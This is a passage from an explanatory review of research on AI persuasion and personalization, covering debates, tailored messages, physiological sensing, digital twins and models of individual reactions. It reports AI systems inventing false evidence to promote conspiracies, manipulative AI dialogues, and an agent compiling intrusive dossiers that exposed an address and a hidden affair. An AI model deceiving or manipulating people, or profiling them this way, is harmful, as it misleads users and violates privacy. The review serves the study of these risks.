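The single message was about 79% as persuasive as the conversation, with an interval from 58% to 101%. Back-and-forth therefore made the AI about a quarter more persuasive, but it may have added nothing. People were more likely to drop out of the conversation (5.1%) than the single message (0.8%). Counting dropouts as unmoved raises the 79% figure to about 82%.

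Volume doesn't explain most of the effect either. The shorter conversations contained 588 words instead of 1,226 and about a third fewer factual claims, but belief fell at least as far on average. Removing the facts weakened the effect much more. The AI without facts still had information about what each person believed and why, so this information achieved little without evidence to counter their reasons.

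No group read a strong generic rebuttal of the same theory, so the experiments don't measure the value of tailoring. Even the single message was tailored, because the AI wrote it after reading the person's explanation. The first experiment also had limited power. It could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 to 7 points between versions, which is more than half of the standard effect.

Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, compared two kinds of tailoring among 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. One AI tailored its arguments to the information behind the person's claim, and another also drew on the person's values. Both fact-checked the claim and reduced belief in it, and their effects did not differ significantly. Both also reduced belief more than a simple, generic statement that the claim was incorrect,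 but that statement contained no evidence, so it was a weak comparison.

False evidence can also persuade. In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), 3,996 Americans discussed with an AI a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The AI substantially raised belief in the theory when it argued for it and substantially lowered belief when it argued against it. Instructing the AI to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. An AI limited to the truth sometimes has no fact that answers a listener's doubt, whereas one that can invent evidence can always make one up.

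### Experts against an AI that writes no faster than they do

Professional persuaders might be expected to win by reading their listeners well, and Hackenburg and colleagues gave them a good chance to do so. After the AI had beaten the elite debaters, 43 of them returned for about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point.

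The coached debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. The researchers then made the AI's replies shorter and slower, much like a debater's. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, but the constrained version averaged 55 words and waited 92 seconds. The difference in persuasive effect between the constrained AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6).

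If the AI had understood its listeners much better than the debaters did, it should have kept some advantage at equal length and speed. Several other results also favour information over insight:

- Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.
- Professional fundraisers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations moved attitudes by 6.9 points, compared with 8.3 for debaters who had not yet had coaching.
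- Human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts in 71% of their conversations. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones.
- None of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect above the AI's average of 13.9 points. The best reached 9.9.

Insight may still have value despite the tie, because the limits on the AI took away more than information. A 55-word reply has room to answer one objection properly, instead of the three or four that fit in 294 words. When the AI had to be brief, listeners' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100, but their feeling of being understood also fell, by 7. The constrained AI made about a third as many claims (12 instead of 37) but kept about 70% of its effect. It may have used its few words on the claims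 that mattered most to the listener, or the first dozen claims may produce most of the effect regardless of who is listening.

Hackenburg and colleagues varied the speed and length of the AI's messages but not the information it had about people, so their results don't show whether personal data helps a brief persuader more than a wordy one. The debates with GPT-4 tentatively suggest that it does.

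### Asking people about themselves

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports results that seem to favour insight. In the second experiment, chatbots argued against people's views on the minimum wage or on college tuition for illegal immigrants. GPT-5.2 then rated 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 for how much the chatbot used each of ten strategies. The researchers compared these ratings with how far people's views had moved on a five-point scale.

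| Strategy | Extra movement per rating point | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting concrete actions, such as signing a petition | 0.379 | 0.337 to 0.421 |
| Building rapport | 0.121 | 0.082 to 0.159 |
| Asking about the person's situation or priorities | 0.085 | 0.056 to 0.114 |
| Responding directly to the person's claims | 0.082 | 0.041 to 0.124 |
| Naming sources and giving numbers | 0.007 | −0.013 to 0.026 |
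| Rebutting or challenging the person | −0.334 | −0.365 to −0.303 |

People moved about 0.34 points more in conversations rated highest for personal questions than in those rated lowest. That is large, given that the four chatbots moved people by 0.41 to 0.58 points on average. Naming sources made almost no difference.

However, Chen and colleagues did not randomly assign these strategies, and they warn against treating the figures as causal effects. A chatbot has little reason to suggest a petition to someone who still disagrees, so many of the suggestions probably resulted from people's change in opinion rather than causing it. Similarly, a chatbot has more to rebut when a person keeps disagreeing. Someone open to changing their mind may also answer questions more fully, which gives the chatbot more to ask about and respond to.

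The researchers did randomly assign whether the chatbot was told simply to persuade or to rely on information. GPT-5 raised the share of people on its side by 20 percentage points with the plain instruction, but by only 11 with the information instruction. Its average rating for personal questions also fell from 4.0 to 2.8, so the focus on facts may have displaced questions about the person. But it also hedged more and suggested fewer actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked slightly fewer personal questions under the information instruction and became slightly more persuasive. These results are good evidence that telling an AI to use more facts doesn't always make it more persuasive, but they don't show that asking about the person does.

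People also wrote little that the chatbots could adapt to. In the median conversation, the chatbot wrote 757 words and the person typed 68. Sixty-eight words are enough to reveal one or two objections, but far too few for a detailed picture of the person.

### Familiar examples, warmth and matching styles

Two newer experiments varied both the AI's manner and its use of personal details, while keeping the underlying case as constant as possible.

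In *Personalized to Persuade*, 407 people read about an invented city that planned a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting aside money for its risks, and an assistant based on GPT-5.4 then gave every participant the same arguments against the experts. The assistant told some participants that it would explain the arguments through their job, studies or hobbies, and used analogies from that field. It was also warm with some participants, using greetings, praise and emojis.

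The assistant was most persuasive when it was neutral and used no personal details. Adding either familiar examples or warmth alone made it less persuasive. Adding both worked better than their separate effects would suggest, but no better than adding neither. These variations had no detectable effect on people's decisions. In every group, most people who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation. A gardening analogy may make an argument easier for a gardener to follow, but it doesn't add a new reason to oppose a flood budget.

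*Annie, Are You Okay?* describes a more successful kind of tailoring. The researchers asked 240 people to rank three anonymized drug-company stocks, discuss them with an AI, and rank them again. The AI used the same evidence with everyone to argue for a ranking the researchers had chosen in advance. In some conversations, it matched its style to the person's personality. In some, it adjusted the framing and emphasis of its arguments to the person's demographics and values.

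Compared with a non-personalized conversation, fitting the arguments to people's circumstances raised the share who reconsidered their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%, a gain of 24 percentage points with an interval of roughly 12 to 36. Matching their style had no reliable effect. The gain is one of the largest for personalization in any of the experiments on AI. The task probably made personalization more effective, because several rankings were defensible, people had no attachment to unnamed companies, and the best stock depends on how much risk someone wants to take. A person's values are a reason to prefer one stock over another, whereas a person's hobby is not a reason to oppose a flood budget.

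Such reasons usually apply less to political attitudes, which people also hold more firmly. The stock result is therefore weak evidence about elections, but good evidence that using personal data can influence choices between similar products, investments or services.

The style result is consistent with earlier experiments in which personality data did little to make individual messages more persuasive. But with 120 people in each half of the comparison, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit.

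### Memory of past conversations

A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations could accumulate far more than 68 words about a person. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to talk to an AI about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Topics included how to set boundaries or repair a friendship. One group's AI received a growing summary of the person's previous conversations. Another's received a profile based on a long questionnaire about personality, life events and habits. The third group's AI started afresh every day.

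How competent and useful people found the AI, and how close they felt to it, changed mainly because they kept talking to it, whether or not it remembered them. The personalized versions did change some attitudes and behaviour around seeking advice and sharing information, and the two kinds of personalization had different effects. These changes could matter for later persuasion, because a person who shares more gives the AI more information to use.

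Akbulut and colleagues did not test whether memory helps an AI persuade someone of a position. They designed the study to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, which is larger than most gains from personalization in other experiments. Their results suggest that regular contact can create much of the closeness that people attribute to being known, at least in the first week. Amodei worries about an agent that gets to know someone over years, and five conversations are a poor test of that.

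### Heart rate and pupil size

People also reveal things without meaning to. *Sensed but Not Told* describes an experiment in which 24 people wore virtual-reality headsets that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each held four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion the participant had chosen. In two of the four, the AI received the measurements after every turn and was instructed to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. Participants learned about this only halfway through.

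People moved 0.57 points further towards the AI's position on a seven-point scale with the signals than without them (interval 0.06 to 1.07). They moved at least one point in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without them. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gain would be about 9.5 points, which is 22 times the gain from personal data in the British conversations.

A result this large from 24 people deserves little confidence. With so few participants, an estimate had to reach about 0.5 points to be statistically significant. If the true gain were a tenth of a point, the experiment would usually have found no significant effect, and any significant gain it did find would have been at least five times the true one. The participants also discussed different topics with and without the signals, so some of the difference may come from the topics.

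Even if the gain is real, the signals may not have caused it. The AI had either both the measurements and the instructions to adapt to them, or neither. When it had both, it asked fewer questions and made more direct statements, which might be more persuasive regardless of what the heart measurements show. The researchers could check this by giving the AI the same instructions with another person's measurements. If it persuaded people just as much, the gain would have come from the change in style rather than from adapting to the listener.

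### When people notice the tailoring

Psychologists have long argued that people become more resistant once they recognize a persuasive tactic. If so, very detailed tailoring could backfire, because a message that fits too well reveals how much the sender knows about the recipient.

Some evidence suggests that personalization may persuade less when people know about it. In *Personalized to Persuade*, an assistant with a neutral tone that openly said it was using the person's background persuaded less than one that did not. But the disclosure came together with the analogies, so either could have reduced persuasion. In the headset experiment, participants' ratings of the AI's persuasiveness fell by about 1.6 points out of seven when they learned about the sensing.

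Although ratings dropped after people learned about the sensing, people moved about as far towards the AI's position as before. This comparison is weak because the warning always came before the third conversation, and people may have grown tired or picked their favourite topics first. But the stock experiment, which had ten times as many people, points in the same direction. Participants noticed that the AI was tailoring its arguments to them and said that it had influenced them more, yet they changed their rankings more often. They did not rate the tailored AI as more trustworthy, more likeable or more often correct, so a company that monitored only user ratings would have missed its influence.

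The conspiracy experiments also give little sign of strong resistance. Telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds reduced the effect by 1.8 points. That difference is well within chance, although the data are also compatible with the warning removing more than half of the effect. The warning was about the AI's aim, not its use of what people had written. Across three experiments with 2,594 people, those with low trust in AI still moved about 10.7 points more than people who discussed an unrelated topic.

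These results fit the earlier finding that matching advertisements kept their advantage even when pop-ups warned people about microtargeting. People may accept an argument that suits them even when they know why they received it. This is reasonable if the argument is sound, since the nurse has no reason to ignore the 1:20 bus just because the chatbot is selling her a pass. False arguments are more worrying. In the experiments with debaters and fundraisers, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

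General warnings may also be too vague to help. One participant in the headset experiment knew that the AI was using bodily signals but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". People would have a much clearer idea of what to resist if a warning marked the sentences the AI had tailored to them and showed what it would have written otherwise.

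## How accurately AI can model an individual

The city that sells bus passes could try to predict three things about Dev, who responds best to the text about late-night buses. It could predict a trait, such as his age or how extraverted he is, an answer he would give, such as a complaint that buses stop too early, or his reaction, meaning how much each text would increase his chance of buying a pass. The city can choose a text directly only from predicted reactions. Traits and answers are useful as far as they help predict reactions, but most research on how well AI can model people is about traits and answers.

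### Traits and personal facts

Before language models, researchers inferred traits from Facebook likes. In 2013, Michal Kosinski and colleagues showed that a statistical model given the likes of one Democrat and one Republican could tell which was which 85% of the time. Two years later, Wu Youyou and colleagues found that personality estimates based on likes had a correlation of 0.56 with people's questionnaire scores, compared with 0.49 for estimates by their Facebook friends. In 2024, Robin Staab and colleagues tested whether language models could infer attributes such as location, age and income from Reddit posts. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time.

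Newer systems can interview people instead of relying on what they have already posted. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), a chatbot's estimates of the Big Five correlated with a standard questionnaire at 0.38 to 0.58, depending on the trait. The same paper lists earlier studies in which language models worked from existing text and reached only 0.25 to 0.40. Participants rated the chatbot's and the questionnaire's profiles about equally accurate, at around 4 out of 5, although a correlation of 0.4 means that the two sets of scores share only 16% of their variation. The highest correlation is about the same as the one for Facebook likes in 2015, so personality inference has improved much less than language models have.

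AI is far better at finding facts. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) built an agent that compiles a dossier on a person from sources anyone can query online. It answered intrusive questions about consenting volunteers' families, relationships and whereabouts as well as professional investigators, at an eighteenth of the cost. Volunteers rated their dossiers as highly accurate and guessed that a human would have needed a median of 30 hours to compile each one. For one dossier, the agent worked out a home address from a family's email domain, which encoded the street and house number. Another revealed an affair that the volunteer had thought was well hidden. A secret like that is more useful for blackmail than for persuasion, but a tailored argument needs facts such as whether someone works nights or has a sick parent.

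A chatbot can also learn about a person by asking questions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, has run an experiment in which AI and human questioners tried to learn a hidden personal fact. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) treats inferring things about people as a separate ability from changing their views. Both matter in the earlier example of the nurse, because the chatbot needed to know about her shift and also needed a night bus to offer her.

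### What an inaccurate estimate is worth

Suppose the city has one text for extraverts and another for introverts. The two are equally good on average, but the extravert text's advantage grows by 2.5 points with each standard deviation of extraversion. If the city knew everyone's true extraversion, it could send each person the better text and gain an average of 1 point over sending everyone the same one.

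Now suppose the city has only an AI's estimate, which has a correlation of 0.4 with true extraversion. People whose estimate is one standard deviation above average are really only 0.4 standard deviations above it, on average. Among them, the extravert text is ahead by 1 point instead of 2.5. Its advantage shrinks in the same proportion at every other level of the estimate, so the gain falls from 1 point to 0.4:

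Gain from an estimated trait = correlation with the true trait × gain from the true trait

The loss is worse if one text is better overall, because a weak estimate seldom justifies using the weaker text. If the introvert text leads by 1 point on average, the earlier formula for two unequal messages gives a gain of 0.58 points with perfect knowledge of extraversion and only 0.08 with the estimate.

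If the two texts are equally good, even a perfect measure of extraversion would raise the city's gain only from 0.4 points to 1. To gain more, the city would need to know something else about people that affects how they react.

### Simulating a person's answers

A language model can use much more information about a person than a few traits. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 Americans by voice for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. Participants also filled in surveys and played games for money. In the latest version of the study, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 received some or all of a participant's material and had to answer new questions as that person would.

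The main test was 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. Park and colleagues excluded the test questions from the material, and dropped from the test any that overlapped substantially with the interview or with other survey questions. Participants answered the questions again two weeks later, which showed how consistent they were. The table's third column divides each method's accuracy by that consistency. The fourth rescales accuracy so that 0% is the score from giving everyone the most common answer and 100% is the score from matching people's own consistency.

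| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers | Relative to people's own consistency | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Survey | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Interview and survey, with a model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
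| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Researchers usually report the third column. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites 0.86 for an earlier version of the same study and 0.88 for another set of simulations. A method that uses no information about the individual already scores 0.75, so these figures can make simulations seem better at modeling a particular person than they are. The fourth column is a better measure of that ability, and the best simulations are still impressive by that measure.

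Demographics barely helped predict people's opinions. In the persuasion experiments, most of the models that used personal data to write political messages or debate people had little more than demographics and party. If a much stronger model can learn almost nothing about someone's opinions from such a profile, those earlier models probably couldn't learn much about how that person would react.

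The improvement came mostly from the data rather than the language models. Decision trees given people's demographics and other survey answers were right 72.6% of the time, although they had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the same questions. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) criticizes studies of individual prediction for usually leaving out such non-AI comparisons.

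More data also brought diminishing returns. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The remaining fifth is about 1,300 words, which is a lot for a persuasive conversation. The median participant in the political chats studied by Chen and colleagues typed 68 words.

Interviews and surveys together also improved personality estimates. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average error was 0.47, compared with 0.65 for demographics alone. Participants' own scores differed by an average of 0.30 when they retook the test. But the interviews and surveys did not improve predictions of choices in the economic games, where participants decided how much real money to share or contribute. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 with all the material, 0.27 with demographics, and 0.28 when predicting the average choice for everyone. People's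 accounts of themselves seem to predict their answers to questions much better than their decisions about money.

### Answers that change from week to week

Participants changed about a fifth of their answers within two weeks. Some will have changed their minds, but many were probably choosing between two options that seemed about equally good, or read a question differently the second time. Even a model that correctly identifies someone as torn between two answers can't predict which one that person will happen to tick.

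A model can predict people's answers somewhat better than their own earlier answers do, so its accuracy can exceed the retest figure. Suppose everyone gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 88% of the time and the opposite answer otherwise. Two answers from the same person then agree 0.88² + 0.12² = 79% of the time. A model that always predicts the usual answer is right 88% of the time, which is the highest accuracy any model could reach, however much data it had.

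The limit for correlations is similar. People's answers to survey questions with ordered options had a correlation of 0.76 across two occasions, so no prediction could have a correlation above √0.76, or 0.87, with their answers on one occasion. The simulations based on interviews and surveys reached 0.64. Park and colleagues estimate a correlation of 0.74 after correcting for instability in both the people and the simulations. That corresponds to just over half of the variation in people's stable opinions, so random variation in answers explains only part of the simulations' error.

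Changes in a person over time also limit persuasion if they affect how the person reacts. The late-bus text may work on Dev the day after he misses the last bus but have no effect a week later. A user model built from old data wouldn't reflect that change, but a chatbot talking to him that day might detect it.

### New questions and digital twins

Questions about politics and religion are close to what people discuss in a long interview. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews directly contain the answer to about one question in ten and provide a basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. But a persuader will often need predictions about something the person has never discussed.

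Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested how accurately AI can model individuals using digital twins, which are AI simulations of real people. The twins were based on Twin-2K-500, an existing dataset in which about 2,000 Americans answered more than 500 questions on their personality, abilities and economic preferences. In the original tests, the twins were about 72% accurate at predicting people's answers, which is 88% of the accuracy people achieved when they answered the same questions twice. Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job, and asked the twins the same questions.

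| Information given to the AI | Accuracy | Correlation with the real people |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None (the AI's default answers) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy is 1 minus the average error divided by the scale's range, so predicting 6 when someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. Even random answers score fairly well. The correlation is more informative because it measures how well the twins' predictions track differences between people. With all 500 answers, the twins captured about 4% of the variation between people on a typical outcome. Compared with the 14 demographic facts alone, the extra data raised the correlation but made no significant difference to accuracy.

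Park and colleagues got better results with a newer model and with questions closer to their data, and it is hard to say which mattered more. They did repeat one of Peng and colleagues' checks. A simulation based on demographics gave the same answer as a simulation of nobody in particular 75% of the time, and the same answer as the real person only 61% of the time. When interviews and surveys were added, it matched the simulation of nobody in particular 64% of the time and the real person 73% of the time. So with this added data, the stronger model did more than give an average American's answers, at least on familiar topics.

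### Groups are easier to predict than individuals

Language models are much better at predicting how a whole sample will respond than how an individual will. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate representative samples of Americans in 70 survey experiments. Across 476 effects, the simulated and actual results had a correlation of 0.85, at least as good as that of human forecasters. *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026) notes that the later version of this work found that the simulations systematically overestimated effect sizes and performed worse on an archive of very large studies.

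This 0.85 measures how well a model ranks effects, whereas the digital twins' 0.20 measures how well they rank people. Part of the difference arises because errors about individuals, and the randomness in people's answers, partly cancel out when a model predicts an average. They don't cancel out when a persuader is choosing a message for one person.

Predicting which groups will react more strongly is a simple form of what personalization requires. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reports that GPT-4's predictions of how effects would differ by characteristics such as gender and ethnicity correlated only weakly with the actual differences. The correlations may be low partly because such differences are often small and experiments measure them imprecisely.

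A model that can predict average effects but not individual ones is most useful for writing a generic message. A city, for example, could generate hundreds of texts about bus passes, use the model to pick the most promising, and test those on real people.

### Predicting who will be moved by which message

A model can predict people's answers well and still be useless for choosing which message to send them. Suppose Carla rates the bus pass 60 without a text, 62 after the late-bus text and 66 after the price text. An AI that predicts 61 every time is never off by more than 5 points, but its predictions don't show that the price text persuades her more.

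Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found this problem when they used three small language models to simulate an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw one of 11 climate interventions or none. The models simulated each participant's beliefs, policy support and environmental action. The models' errors on individual answers averaged 24 to 26 points out of 100, close to the 23 or 24 points for simple regressions trained on real answers. But they misjudged the interventions' average effects by about 9 points, roughly twice as much as the regressions did.

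Li and Ji made their simulated people more realistic by adding examples of how similar respondents had answered. This improved predictions of individual answers for all three models but worsened estimates of the interventions' effects in eight of nine comparisons. The simulations also overstated the link between attitudes and actions. Belief in climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with environmental action among real participants, compared with 0.39 in one model's simulations. A persuader relying on that model would overestimate how many of the people they convinced would act. The three models, which included GPT-4o-mini, were small and already dated. Stronger models may do better, but more accurate predictions of individual answers would not be enough to show that they estimate the effects of interventions better.

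Very few studies have tested predictions of how one person reacts to one message. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), eight language models read online posts in which people explained their views, and judged whether each reply from another user would change the poster's mind. When the models took the role of the poster, their judgements agreed only slightly with what had happened. Some predicted too many changes of mind and others too few. The models had no information about each person beyond what that person had posted, so a richer profile might have helped.

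*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) reports more success with whole conversations. Language models read dialogues between a person and an AI, some of them manipulative, and predicted how far the person's belief had shifted. The correlation between predicted and actual shifts was about 0.2 to 0.5, depending on the model and the type of conversation. But the transcripts include the person's own replies, and a reply such as "I hadn't thought of that" can indicate that the belief has shifted. A persuader has to choose what to write before seeing the reply.

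Even a correct forecast of how far someone will move may help little with tailoring, since people like Edith move far whichever text they get. The correlation between predicted and actual differences in the messages' effects on a person determines the gain from personalization, and neither study measured it.

Such a correlation is hard to measure because people's answers are unstable. Suppose each rating on a 0-to-100 scale includes random variation with a standard deviation of 10 points. The difference between ratings before and after a message then has random variation of about 14 points (√(10² + 10²)). If true reactions have a standard deviation of only 3 points, a model that predicted everyone's true reaction exactly would still have a correlation of only 0.21 with the measured changes. That is about as weak as the digital twins' correlation, even though no user model could choose messages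 better.

Noise in the ratings affects only the measurement and averages out over many people, so it does not reduce what a persuader gains. Researchers can therefore test a user model without measuring anyone's individual reaction. They can compare the average effect of the messages it chooses with that of the best single message, as Tappin and colleagues did with political advertisements. In a similar test of the reward model from the British conversations, personal data added less than a point.

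## Whether small gains reflect weak user models or a real limit

In the British conversations, personal data added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. Someone worried about AI persuasion may conclude that today's user models are crude and that a much better one would add several points, while someone less worried may conclude that most people respond to the same arguments, so even a perfect user model would add very little. There are at least five possible reasons for the small gain.

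| Explanation | What to expect if it is right |
|---|---|
| The persuader knows too little about each person | Richer or more relevant data raise the gain |
| The AI uses the data badly | Better methods raise the gain even with the same data |
| Response heterogeneity is low | The same messages work best on nearly everyone, so better user models add little |
| Generic messages are already strong | The gain shrinks as generic messages improve |
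| The studies are too noisy | Small studies disagree with one another, and large ones find a clear gain |

Better technology could make up for having too little data about users or using it poorly. But even a very capable persuader would gain little from personalization if people respond similarly to the same messages or if generic messages are already strong. Several of these explanations can be true at once.

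### How well each explanation fits

Noise can explain why small studies disagree, but not why the British gain is small. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024), a review of early research, found three studies that compared how targeted and untargeted AI messages affect attitudes, and none showed a significant difference. Even experiments with a few thousand participants would usually miss a half-point gain, so these results are weak evidence that the gain is zero. The British estimate is far more precise, and its interval of 0.22 to 0.64 points rules out a gain of several points from that kind of personalization.

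The strongest sign that richer data help comes from a reanalysis of two large American trials of flu-shot reminders sent by text message. In *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?*, Shchetkina and Berman (2024) used machine learning to predict which message would work best for each person, then compared sending people those messages with sending everyone the single best one.

| | Walmart | Penn Medicine and Geisinger |
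|---|---|---|
| Reminder texts | 22 | 19 |
| People | 689,693 | 74,811 |
| Facts about each person | 12 | 22 |
| Vaccination rate with the best single text | 32% | 33% |
| Relative gain from personalization | 4% | 18% |

The extra facts in the second trial included people's history of flu vaccination. Shchetkina and Berman attribute the larger gain mostly to such facts and partly to differences between the participants. An 18% improvement on a rate of 33% is about 6 percentage points, more than three times the average effect of the texts themselves (1.8 points). This result is surprising enough to need replication, but it fits the idea that past behaviour predicts what will persuade people better than demographics do.

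In the political experiments, adding facts about each person made little difference. This is only weak evidence against the value of richer data, because most of the added facts were more demographics and survey answers. The British chatbots also had people's own reasons for their views, which are much more relevant. But a few sentences of explanation contain far less information than a record of how someone has reacted to hundreds of earlier arguments.

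Some evidence suggests that AI uses personal data badly. Tappin and colleagues targeted political advertisements with a model trained on real reactions, and these did up to 70% better than the best single advertisement. GPT-4 gained nothing when it guessed from a profile. The two experiments used different topics and kinds of message, so the method may not explain the whole difference. The British reward model was also trained on real reactions, but personal data added less than a point.

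Hofer and colleagues found evidence of low heterogeneity. For most of the ratings they collected, stable differences between people accounted for 54% to 82% of the variation, so someone who liked one AI-written message tended to like the others. Like Edith's general readiness to be persuaded, these differences don't help in choosing between messages. The remaining 18% to 46% includes personal fit, but also chance and differences in message quality. However, people also differ in how generously they rate, so these figures are a poor guide to how differently messages would change their minds.

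*Machine learning reveals how personalized climate communication can both succeed and backfire* (2021) describes a model that used 11 characteristics, such as party, ethnicity and age, to reliably predict whose belief in climate change would rise most and whose would fall most. A campaign could use such predictions to avoid messaging people who would react badly. But to choose between two messages, it would also need to know whether the same people react badly to both.

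Heterogeneity depends on the messages as well as the people. In Shchetkina and Berman's model, σ is the spread of people's outcomes after a given message, and ρ is the correlation between one person's outcomes under two different messages. If the two messages are equally good on average,

Gain = 0.40 × σ × √(2 × (1 − ρ))

With σ at 10 points, the gain is 1.8 points when ρ is 0.9 but only 0.8 when ρ is 0.98, because the messages are more nearly interchangeable even though people differ just as much. Shchetkina and Berman calculate that reducing ρ by 1% would have raised the gain in both flu trials by more than increasing σ by 1%. The small gains in the AI experiments may partly reflect a lack of variety among the messages, since GPT-4 often changed the presentation more than the argument, and the British reward model selected among drafts from the same chatbot.

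Another plausible explanation for the small gains is that generic messages are already strong. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, suggests that tailoring AI arguments to people's party may have added little in one study because the AI was already so persuasive without it. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, argues that language models persuade as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments, and that facts matter more than psychological tricks. The larger estimated gain in the brief debates with GPT-4 tentatively supports this explanation.

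### The exchange between Teeny and Matz and Hackenburg and Margetts

Two teams debated these explanations in the journal *PNAS* in 2024. Hackenburg and Margetts had found no gain from giving GPT-4 up to nine facts about each reader. The psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who had co-written the studies on iPhones, Rome and sneakers, responded with a letter titled *We need to understand "When" not "If" generative AI can enhance personalized persuasion*. According to *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (2024), Teeny and coauthors had already proposed asking "when" instead of "if" in 2021, because the evidence on microtargeting was so mixed.

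Hackenburg and Margetts describe two objections in Teeny and Matz's letter. The first is that GPT-4 had not personalized the messages enough. Hackenburg and Margetts agree, since participants had barely noticed that the messages suited people like them. The second is that a null result was to be expected because their study used "simple sociodemographics" instead of "rich psychological characteristics". Hackenburg and Margetts call this claim puzzling, because decades of political science show how strongly party, race, age and gender shape political attitudes. They add that real campaigns have access to these facts but not to psychological profiles, and that their study measured changes in attitude, unlike several of the studies Teeny and Matz cite.

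The reply is convincing about what campaigns could do in 2024, but less convincing about what is possible. Party predicts people's positions on an issue very well, but may not predict which argument would move them. However, there is little evidence that psychological profiles work better in politics. The studies by Teeny and Matz's team compared personalized messages with generic ones only once, and found a clear gain for messages about a trip to Rome but none for messages about sneakers.

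In their original paper, Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations of their own:

- The best case for a policy may rest on the policy's broad appeal and have little to do with who is listening.
- GPT-4 may have been wrong about what particular groups believe. An earlier evaluation of nine language models found that none accurately reproduced the opinions of 22 American demographic groups.
- Training on human feedback may push a model towards the most common view within each group. A message for a typical Democrat could then strike many actual Democrats as a stereotype.

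Small gains from personalization reflect a real limit if the best case for a policy is the same for everyone. They could also result from stereotyping and wrong assumptions about groups, which better models could correct. People were 3 percentage points more likely to identify a personalized message as AI-written than a generic one, a small difference that is consistent with clumsy tailoring.

Hackenburg and Margetts wrote that their findings might be "a lower bound" on what language models can achieve with microtargeting, and recommended trying fine-tuning and conversation. Hackenburg and other colleagues have since tried both in Britain. The estimated gain rose from −1.37 points to 0.43, and they found no sign that fine-tuning alone helped. The results so far are consistent with a lower bound, but after two years of better methods the estimate is still not far above zero.

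Teeny and Matz have since developed a research framework for the question of "when". Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) reports that the framework distinguishes how AI gathers personal information, what type it gathers, and how it uses that information to personalize messages. A null result from one combination, such as demographics in a prompt, is weak evidence about the others.

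### Why the present data cannot decide

If the messages are equally good, the gain is *r* × *s* × *m*(*K*), where *r* is the accuracy of the user model's predictions, *s* is response heterogeneity and *m*(*K*) depends on the number of messages, *K*. If a persuader with ten messages gains 0.43 points, *r* × *s* must be about 0.28, since *m*(10) is 1.54. A weak user model with high heterogeneity could give that product, and so could an accurate model with low heterogeneity.

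| | Heterogeneity, *s* | Accuracy, *r* | Gain today | Gain with perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak user model | 3 points | 0.09 | 0.43 | 4.6 |
| Real limit | 0.3 points | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.46 |

In the top row, the user model barely predicts how people will react, and a perfect one would gain more than ten times as much. In the bottom row, the user model is already nearly perfect. An experiment that measures only the gain gives the same result in both cases, and repeating it on a million people would only make the estimate of 0.43 more precise.

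Measuring *r* separately would settle the question, but researchers have mostly measured how well AI predicts traits and answers, not differences in reaction. Those predictions are only modestly accurate, which makes 0.93 look implausibly high. That value is still possible, because a user model that predicts personality poorly could still be good at the simpler task of choosing between two arguments.

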